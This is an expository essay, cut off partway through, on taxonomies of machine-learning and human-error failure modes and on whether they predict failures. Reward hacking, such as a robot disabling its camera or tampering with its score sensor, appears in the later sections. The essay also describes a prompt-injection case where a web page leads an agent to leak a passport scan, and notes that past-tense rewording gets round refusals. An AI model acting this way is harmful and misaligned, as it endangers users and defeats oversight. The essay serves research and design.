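# Taxonomies of machine learning failure modes and their usefulness for design

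## What would make a list of machine learning failures useful to a designer?

A taxonomy of machine learning failures is a set of named categories for the ways these systems fail, with rules for deciding which category a case belongs to. The best-known lists are "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Microsoft's catalogue of intentional and unintentional failures, MITRE ATLAS and, since 2025, several that researchers have built from the recorded runs of AI agents. One hope behind them is that someone who knows how systems tend to fail should be able to design the next one to fail less. Interface designers already have a comparable tool in categories of human error, such as slips (the right intention, the wrong action) and mistakes (the wrong intention or plan). Whether the machine lists can help designers in the same way depends partly on how well the human categories do, and it would be unwise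 to assume that either helps.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a model, roughly, as a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, classifications or new content. Developers run the program on a very large number of examples, and when its output is wrong, a training algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights. A large model has billions or even trillions of weights. The resulting program can handle new inputs using patterns that no developer wrote into it.

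If an invoicing program adds tax twice, a programmer can find the line of code responsible and correct it. When a model misreads an invoice, there is no such line to find, because what the model learned is spread across its weights. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Repairs are also less certain. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but putting such a request in the past tense has sometimes been enough to get round the refusal. Most products wrap the model in ordinary software, so some of their failures are ordinary bugs. For the rest, grouping failures that look alike is often the best anyone can do while the cause is unknown.

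An agent is a language model (a model trained on text to produce text) that acts in steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. A trace is the full record of one run by an agent or a group of agents. Prompt injection is text that someone puts in material a language model reads, which the model then follows as an instruction. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use, as when a model trained on daylight photographs is used at night.

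### Failure, cause and harm

Engineers were listing failures long before machine learning. IEEE's *Failure Mode* defines a failure mode as the specific way in which a component or system stops performing its required function. A capacitor, for example, can fail open, fail short or drift in value, and each affects the surrounding circuit differently. Machine learning models seldom stop working outright, so it suits them better to define a failure mode more loosely, as a recurring way in which a system departs from what it was meant to do.

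*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses "failure" only for the moment when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. It calls the cause a fault, and a fault can lie dormant for years. FIDES's *Definitions*, from a handbook on the reliability of electronics, adds a useful middle term, the failure mechanism, which is the chain of cause and effect between the cause and the failure mode.

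Suppose an agent is booking a hotel, and one hotel's web page contains a hidden line instructing any AI that reads it to forward the customer's passport scan to an e-mail address. The agent does so, and a month later a stranger opens a bank account in the customer's name. The failure is that the agent sent a document to someone the customer never chose. Its causes include the planted text and the agent's permission to send e-mail. The harm is identity theft. The failure would have been the same even if the address had been dead and no harm had followed. The causes matter most to whoever has to fix the system, and there is usually more than one to address. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests cleaning the text that reaches an agent and blocking the agent from sites known to carry malicious text.

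Lists often mix the three. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) sorts 499 incidents using 14 "sociotechnical failure modes", and the examples in its codebook include both hallucination and malicious use. Hallucination, the presenting of false information as fact, is something a system does, while malicious use is something a person does with a system that may be working as its makers intended. Mixing them is reasonable in a study of how harm comes about, but a designer would need to address some entries by improving the model and others by monitoring users more closely. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) records a failure mode and a harm separately for each of 1,331 incidents involving children, so researchers can examine which failures occur with which harms.

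Even careful lists of failures can classify the same case differently without being wrong, because their authors choose categories in different ways. According to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), Microsoft's team classifies agent failures by their impact on safe operation, another group derives its categories from traces, and the AIAAIC repository sorts its incidents into nine types of harm.

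A taxonomy differs from a list of headings in having rules for assigning cases. The codebook of *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), for example, distinguishes harm that arises in the system's own behaviour, harm that arises in people's interactions with the system, and harm to wider institutions or markets. Many incidents involve more than one of these, so coders must pick the first at which harm occurred. That rule is debatable, but it does give coders a way to classify such incidents.

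### What else a list can be for

A list of failures that doesn't help designers may still be useful for other purposes. The oldest of these is to give people a shared vocabulary. The work behind the definitions of Avižienis and colleagues began with a joint committee in 1980, and they wanted specialists in different kinds of systems and failures to understand one another.

Lists of failures are also used in incident reporting. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, held 1,366 incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). In principle, categories make such a collection searchable, but most of the database's reports have only basic details and few taxonomy labels. The database hosts several taxonomies, some sorting by cause and some by harm, because its founders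 assumed that reasonable people would classify the same incident differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, arguing that the taxonomies answer different questions.

Definitions of failure need more care in law, where they create duties. Under the EU AI Act, the category of an incident sets the deadline for reporting it: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious incidents. California's SB 53 also makes some events reportable before anyone is hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Legal categories have to be clear enough to enforce, but they need not identify which part of the system an engineer should change.

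### Four tests and a cash machine

For a designer the demands are stiffer. Four tests cover most of them:

- Agreement: different people give the same failure the same label.
- Coverage: new failures fit the existing categories.
- Prediction: a designer can tell from the taxonomy which failures a given system will show, before anyone has observed them.
- Remedy: a category leads to a design change that measurably reduces that failure.

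A category can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. People would agree almost perfectly on which failures to label "the system gave a wrong answer," and the label would cover many failures, but it would not help a designer.

A simple example of passing is the bank card that people used to leave in cash machines. Lockton and colleagues, quoted in Quality and Innovation's *practical poka yoke* (2018), attribute this mainly to older machines handing over the cash before they returned the card. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, treat the forgotten card as a typical "postcompletion error", in which someone omits a step that remains after they have met the main goal of a task.

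A list of failures is more useful if people agree on how to classify them. Two people watching a customer walk away from a cash machine without the card would probably both call it a postcompletion error. They might disagree if the customer wrongly believed that the machine had kept the card, since that customer forgot nothing. An experiment can use a stricter definition. In *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors*, Ratwani and Trafton (2011) had students fill in orders for ships on a screen, where the last step was to click a "complete contract" button after a pop-up had already confirmed the order. They counted it as a postcompletion error when a student skipped the button and started the next order, but not when a student repeated an earlier step.

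Measuring agreement takes some care, because people who label at random also agree quite often. Suppose two labellers read 200 records, and each marks a certain failure type as present in 20% of them, or 40 records. They give the same answer on 85%, or 170 records. By chance alone, both would mark a given record with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so they would agree 68% of the time without reading a word. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from that chance level towards perfect agreement:

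kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Where kappa was 0.53, both labellers put the same 25 records in the category, and each marked another 15 that the other did not. They therefore agreed on fewer than half of the 55 records that at least one of them marked.

A kappa of 0.53 is "moderate" on the scale of Landis and Koch but "weak" on McHugh's stricter one. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study, presents both scales. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that Landis and Koch themselves called their cut-offs arbitrary. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly every case gets the same answer. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters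 agreed 97% of the time on one item, but a version of kappa for several raters was 0.027, because chance accounts for almost all the agreement when answers are that lopsided. A low kappa on a rare failure is therefore weak evidence that the category is bad, and it helps to see the counts as well.

The category covers a wide range of errors, including leaving the original on the photocopier, leaving the petrol cap off the car and sending an e-mail without its attachment. It also covers a railway accident that Ratwani and Trafton describe from January 2005, in which a crew finished work on a track and forgot to set the switch back, and nine people died when a freight train took the wrong line. The category excludes skipping or repeating a step in the middle of a task, which seems to have a different explanation. This exclusion is useful because a category that included every lapse would not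 explain any of them. Coverage is harder to maintain in lists of machine learning failures because the technology keeps changing. Sidhu and colleagues remark that if a list organised by technical method dated from before the transformer (the design behind most current large models), most incidents would now fall under "other".

Prediction is a harder test, and the category doesn't really pass it for the original cash machine, because people were losing cards before psychologists named the error. The psychologists added a mechanism. On Byrne and Bovair's account, the main goal keeps the smaller steps active in memory, so once the customer has the cash, the last step, taking back the card, can be forgotten. The account applies to any machine whose order of steps is known, including one that nobody has used yet. American banks' later switch to chip cards was something like a trial of it. By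 2011 most machines had customers swipe the card, so they had no card to leave behind, but chip cards have to stay in the machine. Johnson (2015), in *Will Chip-Equipped ATM Cards Be Easier to Lose?*, answered "Probably", after almost walking away from a card himself. Digital Transactions News' *Eye on ATMs & Kiosks* reports that forgotten cards became a problem at INTRUST Bank in Kansas about six months after it converted its machines. A shop clerk held up a stack of them from a single weekend, though the bank's operations supervisor said it "wasn't a huge issue". Johnson relied more on experience than theory, but a designer could make the same forecast from the theory by knowing only the order of steps.

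A single correct prediction proves little, so predictions should be scored by counting hits, misses and false alarms. A hit is a predicted failure that happened, a miss is a failure that happened but wasn't predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted failure that didn't happen. Ratwani and Trafton tested a formula that used students' eye movements to estimate the probability that they were about to forget the last click. When set to raise an alarm at an estimated probability of 75%, the formula had 15 hits and 3 misses on the 18 occasions when students forgot, and 11 false alarms on the 208 occasions when they remembered.

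Those figures look strong partly because the students forgot so often. The experimenters kept interrupting them with sums, which raised the error rate from 0.6% in undisturbed trials to 9.4%. If the formula's hit and false alarm rates stayed the same in undisturbed work, then over 1,000 last steps it would catch about 5 of 6 errors and raise about 50 false alarms. A list of failures can have the same problem. If it is long enough to mention everything, it will leave nothing out, but its readers will spend most of their time guarding against failures that would not have happened. In a fair trial of a list, the designer would write down which failures a new system will and will not show before anyone tests the system.

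The last requirement is a remedy. If people forget their card because they came for the cash, the machine should return the card first. *A Note on Formal User Modelling in User Interface Design* explains that this order works because customers want the cash for its own sake but have to retrieve the card only because the machine required it. The firmest measurements come from the laboratory. Ratwani and Trafton cite an experiment by Byrne and Davis in which removing the last step from a task eliminated the error. Where a redesign would be too expensive, as in a cockpit, a warning can make the error less frequent. Students forgot the last step 1.7% of the time when Ratwani and Trafton showed them a red arrow at moments of high risk, compared with 9.4% in a group without the arrow.

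It is harder to say how much the category contributed to the fix. A bank that knew its customers were losing cards might have tried returning the card first without having heard of postcompletion errors. It might also have settled for a louder beep, which is what Johnson's machine had. The category is useful if it helps designers find the better change sooner, or make it before anyone loses a card.

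## How well do human error categories predict what users will get wrong?

A designer would like to foresee other slips besides the forgotten bank card. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) reviewed roughly 1,000 incidents in which someone did something they did not intend. About 200 came from Norman's own collection, and the rest from other psychologists, studies of pilots' errors and official accident reports.

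Norman explains these slips with a theory of how people carry out practised actions. The basic unit is a schema, an organised piece of knowledge that can direct an action. An intention such as driving home is a high-level schema, and forming it activates many lower ones, for steering, braking and taking the right turnings. Each of these then runs when the situation matches its conditions, so a practised driver can decide to go home without having to think about most of the details. A very active schema can run even when the situation matches its conditions only roughly.

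Norman describes a capture error this way: "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." His example is a trip to buy fish. The way to the fish shop is nearly the same as the way home, so the driver only has to add a schema for the turning where the two routes part. If that schema isn't active enough at the turning, the driver follows the more familiar route and arrives home without any fish.

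Much about this driver's error could be predicted without knowing the driver. Two routines begin with the same steps, and one is much better practised. The error should therefore happen where the routines diverge, with the more common one replacing the rarer one, so the driver will seldom end up at the fish shop when trying to get home. James Reason, a psychologist whose examples Norman used, added that a habit is more likely to intrude when the person is preoccupied and has used the habit often and recently. The theory doesn't predict how often such errors will happen. Norman gives no percentages even for the slips in the collection, because observers are selective about what they write down.

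The same reasoning applies to software. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) gives the example of someone who closes a document after editing it for an hour, sees a box asking whether to close without saving, and clicks Yes without thinking. If Yes is usually the right answer to such boxes, a designer could have predicted that the user would click it out of habit when it was wrong.

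Other researchers had sorted errors by their outward form, as omissions (leaving something out), commissions (doing something extra) or substitutions (doing one thing in place of another). Norman objected that such schemes don't help anyone understand the mechanisms behind errors and soon become large and unwieldy. The trip that ended without fish is an omission if one looks at the missed turning and a substitution if one looks at the destination, but neither label would help anyone predict which turning a driver would miss.

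One drawback of sorting slips by mechanism, however, is that nobody can see the mechanism. Reason recorded a person who picked up a ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in" at it. Norman classifies this as a mode error, in which someone misjudges the situation they are in, but adds that it may also involve a description error (an intention too vague to pick out the right action) and could be a capture error too. Starting a car engine that is already running could be a repeated step or a mode error. Norman thinks most slips have several causes, so some of this overlap is probably real. The overlap still makes it doubtful that two people would sort the slips the same way, and the article includes no test of this.

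### Design rules from slips

Norman turned the categories into advice for designers in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983). According to the summary in O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, each main kind of slip has its own rule.

For capture errors, the rule is to avoid overlapping command sequences. For example, a designer can make sure that the command for deleting a file doesn't begin with the same keystrokes as the command for saving it. For mode errors, the rule is to give better feedback about the state of the system. Norman's 1981 article describes a text editor in which typing the word "edit" while the program was expecting commands destroyed the entire manuscript and the usual means of undoing the damage. A clear sign of which mode the editor was in might have prevented that. Caps Lock causes milder mode errors, and Calvin University uses it as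 a teaching example.

In the description errors Norman collected, people put the lid of a sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size opening, and threw a dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. Designers can address such errors by arranging the system so that things that do different jobs look and feel different. In *Basic HCI Principles*, Holleis (2009) gives the example of a car's filling holes for different fluids, which differ in size, position, colour and how they open.

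A person can also forget an intention partway through carrying it out. One of Norman's informants stood staring into the refrigerator, wondering why. The design rule for this kind of error is to provide reminders. Norman adds that people will make errors whatever the designer does, so the system should be insensitive to them. An undo command achieves this better than an "Are you sure?" box, since people can learn to click through the box out of habit.

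These rules follow naturally from the categories, but designers could have reached some of them without a taxonomy. In *Error by design*, Stanton and Baber retell a case from the 1940s, when Alphonse Chapanis asked why pilots who had just landed so often retracted the landing gear instead of the flaps. The two switches were identical and side by side. Chapanis proposed separating them and making them distinguishable, or disabling the landing gear switch once the aircraft was down. Norman's rules gave the same remedy for description errors about forty years later. A general category is more useful to a designer who has had no accidents to learn from, because it gives them a reason to look for identical neighbouring switches.

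All of these errors are slips. Norman deliberately left out mistakes, which come from faulty decisions and problem solving. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, developed a wider scheme that classifies errors by how much knowledge-based thinking they involve, as De Montfort University's *Types of Error* explains. Skill-based behaviour is very well learned and largely automatic. In rule-based behaviour, people recognise a familiar situation and apply a rule they know for it. In knowledge-based behaviour, they have no such rule and must work out what to do.

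Reason built on these levels in *Human Error* (1990), placing slips and lapses of memory at the skill-based level and mistakes at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels. Someone who presses the wrong button on a ticket machine has made a slip. Someone who follows a usually sound rule and buys a single ticket on a day when a return is cheaper has made a rule-based mistake. A tourist who misunderstands how the fare zones work has made a knowledge-based mistake. The levels interact, so one purchase can involve all three.

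### A prediction that researchers have tested

Norman's list includes skipping a step, but a designer can't use it to predict which step people will skip. The postcompletion error is more specific because it always involves forgetting the last step. If Byrne and Bovair are right that remembering this step depends on working memory, the limited store that holds what a person is currently doing, giving people something else to remember should make them forget the last step more often.

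In one experiment, people learned procedures in a computer game about operating a spaceship, and some of them had to do a second task at the same time. Postcompletion errors made up a larger share of all errors than expected by chance, and the effect of the extra load depended on each person's working memory capacity. The players had learned the procedures, so ignorance does not explain the errors well. This is stronger evidence than anecdotes because the experiment tested a prediction that could have failed.

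A later computer model, in *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding*, reproduces this interaction between load and capacity, the effect of interruptions that Ratwani and Trafton found, and some errors in a different task where people repeat or omit steps. These results suggest that one account of memory can cover several of the categories that Norman listed separately, although reproducing known results is easier than predicting new ones.

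The same explanation also suggests the remedy of returning the card before the cash, provided the designer knows what the user will see as the main goal. The category is precise, but it covers only one kind of error.

### Vending machines and ticket machines

Several methods are meant to give designers a list of what is likely to go wrong with a new machine. One is the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which David Embrey developed for the nuclear and petrochemical industries. The analyst breaks a task down into goals and steps, then classifies each step as an action, a retrieval of information, a check, a selection or a communication. Each type has its own list of possible errors. The list for actions has ten, including "operation omitted" and "wrong operation on right object". The analyst judges which errors are credible for each step, notes their likely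 consequences and whether the user could recover, and suggests a remedy.

Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI) starts with the same kind of breakdown but adds a diagram of the machine's states, such as waiting for coins or waiting for a selection. The analyst lists every state along both sides of a table and marks each transition from one state to another as impossible, possible and helpful ("legal"), or possible and unhelpful ("illegal"). The illegal transitions are the predicted errors, and the designer should try to make them impossible.

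Neither method relies much on Norman's categories. SHERPA mostly uses the outward forms of error that Norman found unhelpful, and TAFEI doesn't need a list of error types. Their results are therefore better evidence for careful task analysis than for the theory of slips.

In *Validating TAFEI*, Stanton and Baber asked 72 students to predict the errors people would make when buying a 24p chocolate bar from a vending machine with a 50p coin. Observers had secretly watched 75 purchases and found nine types of error, such as pressing the wrong number, pushing the flap too early and leaving the change behind. All the students attended a two-hour lecture and video on human error, which covered slips, lapses and mistakes. Half made their predictions from that alone. The other 36 had an extra hour of training in TAFEI and received a ready-made breakdown of the task and a diagram of the machine's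 states.

| Group | Mean hits (of 9) | Mean false alarms | Sensitivity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture only | 2.8 | 1.8 | about 0.64 |
| TAFEI, first attempt | 4.3 | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| TAFEI, second attempt | 5.4 | 1.9 | 0.78 |
| TAFEI, third attempt | 5.4 | 2.2 | 0.79 |

The sensitivity index in the last column combines the share of real errors that the analyst predicted with the share of non-errors that the analyst rightly left out:

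index = ½ × [hits / (hits + misses) + 1 − false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)]

A correct rejection is an error that the analyst did not predict and that did not happen. For the first attempt with TAFEI, the average student had 4.3 hits, 4.7 misses, 1.5 false alarms and 67.5 correct rejections:

index = ½ × [4.3 / 9 + 1 − 1.5 / 69] ≈ 0.73

Stanton and Baber did not report an index for the lecture-only group. The 0.64 figure comes from putting that group's averages into the same formula, with the same 69 non-errors.

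The index runs from 0 to 1, but an analyst who predicts nothing scores 0.5, and so does one who predicts everything. A score of 0.73 is therefore a little under halfway from useless to perfect. False alarms also carry little weight in the formula. With nine real errors and 69 non-errors, it takes nearly eight extra false alarms to cancel out one extra hit.

This leniency matters when comparing TAFEI with SHERPA. Stanton and Baber cite an earlier study in which novices using SHERPA on the same kind of task averaged 15.4 false alarms, about ten times as many as with TAFEI, but still had an index between 0.73 and 0.76. If there were again nine real errors, those figures imply about six hits among about 21 predictions. A TAFEI user on a first attempt had about four hits among six. The designer of a vending machine might well prefer the shorter list, but the designer of a nuclear plant might not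 mind extra false alarms if the list catches more errors. In Stanton and Baber's direct comparison in *Error by design*, SHERPA users also had more hits and more false alarms than TAFEI users.

The group without a method is the most relevant to judging human error categories. These students, usually described as unaided, had just learned about slips, lapses and mistakes, and they all knew the machine. They still missed about two thirds of the errors. (The text of the paper gives hit rates of 25% without TAFEI and 39% with it, because it counts 11 observed errors. The tables and appendix use nine, which makes the rates 31% and 48%.) The experiment shows that knowing the categories was not enough, but it can't show whether they helped, because every group had the lecture.

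It is also uncertain whether TAFEI itself made the difference. The students who used it also had a written list of the steps, which the others did not, and reading down that list and imagining each step going wrong might have produced some of the gain. The later improvement is even weaker evidence, because between attempts the students could look at the record of what customers had actually got wrong, and they then made predictions for the same machine. Only one of the 36 predicted on the first attempt that customers would push the flap too early, and 14 did so on the third. They had probably learned something about this flap that would not necessarily help with another machine.

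Experts may do better. Baber and Stanton (1996), in *Human error identification techniques applied to public technology*, applied both methods to a ticket machine on the London Underground and compared the predictions with more than 300 purchases. SHERPA, under the name Predictive Human Error Analysis, predicted 12 types of error, and nine occurred. TAFEI predicted ten, and all occurred. The index was about 0.8. These are good results, but they come from only two analysts, both experts in the methods, and the study did not compare their predictions with what other experts would have guessed without a method.

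Baber and Stanton found that predicting errors took far less time than observing them. But 90% of the error types appeared in the first 20 purchases, and no new ones appeared after 75. If the machine already exists, a designer could find most of the error types by watching people use it for an hour or two. The prediction methods are more useful before there is a machine to observe.

*Error analysis of ticket vending machines* (1998) predicted users' errors from a brief inspection before observing people using three machines, in two periods five years apart. The predictions matched much of the pattern of errors, and the predicted categories mostly explained the differences between the machines. Some errors did not fit any category. The paper concludes that the method is good enough for relatively simple interfaces such as these.

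### The flight deck

Airliners are a harder case, and their designers cannot wait for complaints. In *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, Harris, Stanton and colleagues asked eight graduate engineers to predict pilots' errors during an automatic landing at New Orleans. None was an expert in aviation or human error. They had seen SHERPA demonstrated on an in-car task and had practised it on one other non-flying task. They received a breakdown of the landing into about 22 subtasks, photographs of the controls and a demonstration on a flight simulator. They made their predictions twice, four weeks apart.

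Accident reports seldom describe small errors with knobs and switches, so the researchers sent a questionnaire to pilots who flew the aircraft. The 46 who replied reported 57 types of error that they or a colleague had made. By far the most common was turning the heading knob instead of the speed knob, which 78% had done themselves. Norman would call that a description error. About 15% had set an altitude that they wanted out of the way and then pulled the knob out of habit, a likely capture error, and 9% had misread which descent mode the aircraft was in. Norman's categories therefore fit errors in a cockpit designed after he wrote, at least when someone applies them after the event.

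SHERPA predicted that pilots might set the speed with the heading knob. An extract from the analysis lists leaving the approach path as a possible consequence and recommends clearer labels and more space between the controls, which is nearly the same advice Chapanis gave about the landing gear.

The overall scores depend heavily on whether the analysts' predictions are scored individually or pooled. The analysts' average index was 0.68 on the first attempt and 0.71 on the second. Harris and colleagues also pooled the predictions, counting an error as predicted if any analyst had named it. This gave 52 hits, 5 misses, 4 false alarms and 179 correct rejections, with an index above 0.9.

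The pooled score is hard to accept at face value. Single analysts had between 29 and 86 false alarms on the first attempt, and pooling should add these together, yet the pooled score includes only four. The pooled table covers 240 possible errors and most of the individual results cover about 373, so the two must be counting different things, but the paper does not explain how they relate. The pilots' questionnaire also drew largely on the same task breakdown that the analysts had, so an error that the breakdown made easy to imagine was more likely to appear on both lists. The study had no unaided group, so it does not show how many of the 57 errors an engineer would have listed just from looking at the photographs.

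Some of the same researchers then developed the Human Error Template (HET) specifically for flight decks. It applies the same 12 error types to every step, including failing to do the task, doing it too late, using the wrong part of the interface, and "other". The analyst estimates the likelihood and consequences of each credible error, and a step fails if both are high. Stanton, Harris and colleagues (2006), in *Predicting design induced pilot error using HET (human error template)*, found that it outperformed SHERPA and two other methods on an approach and landing. *Predicting design-induced error in the cockpit* describes a validation with 37 analysts, in which HET had the most hits and a significantly higher sensitivity index than the other methods.

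HET, the simplest list, performed best, which is a little surprising. SHERPA requires the analyst to decide first what type of behaviour a step involves, and that decision may add more effort and disagreement than it is worth. But the comparison included only structured methods, so it ranks HET against the others without showing how much any of them adds to an engineer's ordinary judgement. The researchers who tested HET had also designed it for this kind of task.

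### Limits and objections

Analysts disagree with one another even when they have the same method and materials. On their first attempt, 19 of the 36 students who used TAFEI predicted that customers would fail to turn the handle. On the flight deck, the best of the eight SHERPA analysts had 83 hits on the first attempt and the worst had 38. Stanton and Baber also measured consistency over time. For students using TAFEI, the correlation between their index on the first and second attempts was 0.46, and between the second and third it was 0.67. But a student could get the same score twice with quite different predictions, so this measures agreement only indirectly.

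Using several analysts can help, but it is not always the best option. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2009) combined the predictions of several analysts using several methods in *Predicting pilot error*. The combination did better than three of the four methods used alone, but not better than the fourth, HET.

The methods also require knowing the correct sequence of actions in advance. An analyst using TAFEI can classify a transition as illegal only because the task breakdown specifies what the user should do next. Buying chocolate has such a sequence, and so does the routine landing that Harris and colleagues chose, which involved no unusual procedures. A crew dealing with an unfamiliar fault may have to invent the sequence as they go. Stanton and Baber say TAFEI suits discrete, step-by-step tasks, usually with one user and one device, and they doubt that a novice could analyse a complex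 system successfully.

For similar reasons, mistakes are probably harder to predict than slips. A slip depends on things a designer can inspect, such as two similar knobs or a step left over at the end, while a mistake depends on what the user believes. An analyst using SHERPA can attach "wrong selection made" to any choice, but predicting which wrong option the tourist will pick requires some idea of how the tourist thinks the fare zones work. Neither the vending machine study nor the landing study scored slips and mistakes separately, so the size of the difference is unknown.

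A deeper objection is that naming an error does not explain it. The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker have long argued that "human error" is a judgement people make once they know how things turned out. On this view, an investigator who writes that a pilot "selected the wrong mode" has only restated the event, and still has to explain why the selection made sense to the pilot at the time, given the displays, the workload, the training and the airline's procedures. Sorting hundreds of such events into categories leaves out the circumstances needed to explain them. The review *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* reaches the related but milder conclusion that work on individual error has been useful, but the field should move on to studying failures of whole systems.

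Hollnagel complained that researchers could choose only between elegant theories that predicted no errors, such as Reason's, and methods that predicted errors but had no theory behind them. Stanton and Baber quote this complaint with some sympathy. Hollnagel developed the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method to try to combine theory with prediction, and he and two colleagues reported a 68.6% match between predicted and actual outcomes.

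Hollnagel's objection applies strongly to labels such as "operation omitted". It applies less to the capture error, which comes with an explanation of why the driver missed the turning and what would have to change. The postcompletion error comes with both an explanation and an experiment. These two categories are narrow exceptions, and the methods that produce long lists of predictions make little use of them.

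Defenders of the prediction methods can also reply that the methods are meant to improve the machine, not to explain accidents or blame anyone. Stanton and Baber regard "designer error" as the underlying cause of user error. An engineer who learns that pilots will confuse two knobs can move the knobs without a full account of any pilot's reasoning. Dekker may agree, at least about cockpits, since he co-authored both the 2006 and 2009 papers on HET.

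## What do the categories of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predict?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known list of machine learning failures, sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, much as Norman sorted slips by what produces them. An accident here is harmful behaviour that the designer did not intend, so the list leaves out deliberate misuse. Most of the examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more of it. The formula for the reward is the system's objective.

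They illustrate the list with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| Problem | Where the design goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective leaves out things that matter | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | Disable its own camera so that it sees no mess |
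| Scalable oversight | The right objective is too expensive to check often | Throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | The robot has to try things in order to learn | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distribution shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Clean a factory floor with habits that were safe only in an office |

Side effects and reward hacking both start with a wrong objective, so they would cause trouble even if a cleaning robot learned perfectly from unlimited data. The oversight problem arises when the designer can recognise good work but checking every case is impractical. The robot cannot, for example, ask everyone in the office about every object on the floor. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can arise even when the objective is right, because they come from how the robot learns or what it learns from.

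Causal categories like these could be useful to a designer. A robot might break a vase because nobody penalised it for breaking things, or because it trained in offices without vases, and the two cases need different repairs. But a designer can't tell the cause from the broken vase alone, and Norman's mechanisms have the same problem. The categories also overlap. Hiding a mess is given as an example of reward hacking and appears again in the discussion of oversight. Amodei and colleagues did not test whether two people would sort the same accidents the same way.

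Later schemes kept much of this structure. DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small computer games for testing agents. In 2018 DeepMind researchers proposed three headings: specification (the objective captures what people want), robustness (the system keeps to it under unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and assurance (people can monitor and control the system while it runs). A 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues covers robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider system around a model, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes as a wider scope than the 2016 list. Microsoft reused several of the 2016 categories in its own catalogue. The later schemes are partly lists of tasks for designers, because assurance and monitoring are not causes of failure in the same sense as a wrong objective. Poor monitoring may let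 a robot go on breaking vases, but it doesn't make the robot break them.

Reward hacking is the best category to test, because researchers have studied it most closely and now measure it in current agents.

### Why a good measure goes bad

Amodei and colleagues trace reward hacking to six sources. One is that a robot can see only part of the office it cleans, so its designer has to reward the absence of visible mess instead of a clean office. Another is that an agent may be able to tamper with whatever computes its reward. Their example is a board-game player that tampers with the sensor that counts the score.

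A third source is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A designer might notice that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and reward it for using bleach. The robot could then earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

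- Regressional: choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure also selects for the measure's errors. In *Embedded Agency* (2019) the example is picking a basketball team on height alone.
- Extremal: the choice leads into a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as when the wind is too strong for the gauge and the gauge reads low.
- Causal: acting on the measure breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who raises pupils' marks has not taught them anything.
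- Adversarial: someone with other goals exploits the measure. In a story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras.

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that the true cleanliness of many rooms averages 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 8, and that the robot's sensor adds an unrelated error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 6. The variances are the squares of these, 64 and 36. If both quantities follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, then the expected cleanliness of a room that scores 85 is

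60 + (85 − 60) × 64 / (64 + 36) = 76

A room that scores 95 has an expected cleanliness of 82.4. The overstatement has grown from 9 points to 12.6, but the room with the higher score is still cleaner on average. The regressional variant alone therefore makes results fall short of the designer's expectations without making them worse, and a designer who knows the two variances can allow for it. The extremal variant is harder to foresee, according to *Embedded Agency*, because behaviour changes sharply once the system leaves its usual range.

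The assumption of normal errors matters a lot here. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very good outcomes, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. For example, if a sensor occasionally reads 100 in a filthy room, the rooms with the best scores could be dirtier than those scoring just below them.

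### The overoptimisation curves

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, examines how far developers can push this training before the answers get worse, and expresses Goodhart's law in formulas.

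Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimised a language model against one of the small ones, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first, then fell.

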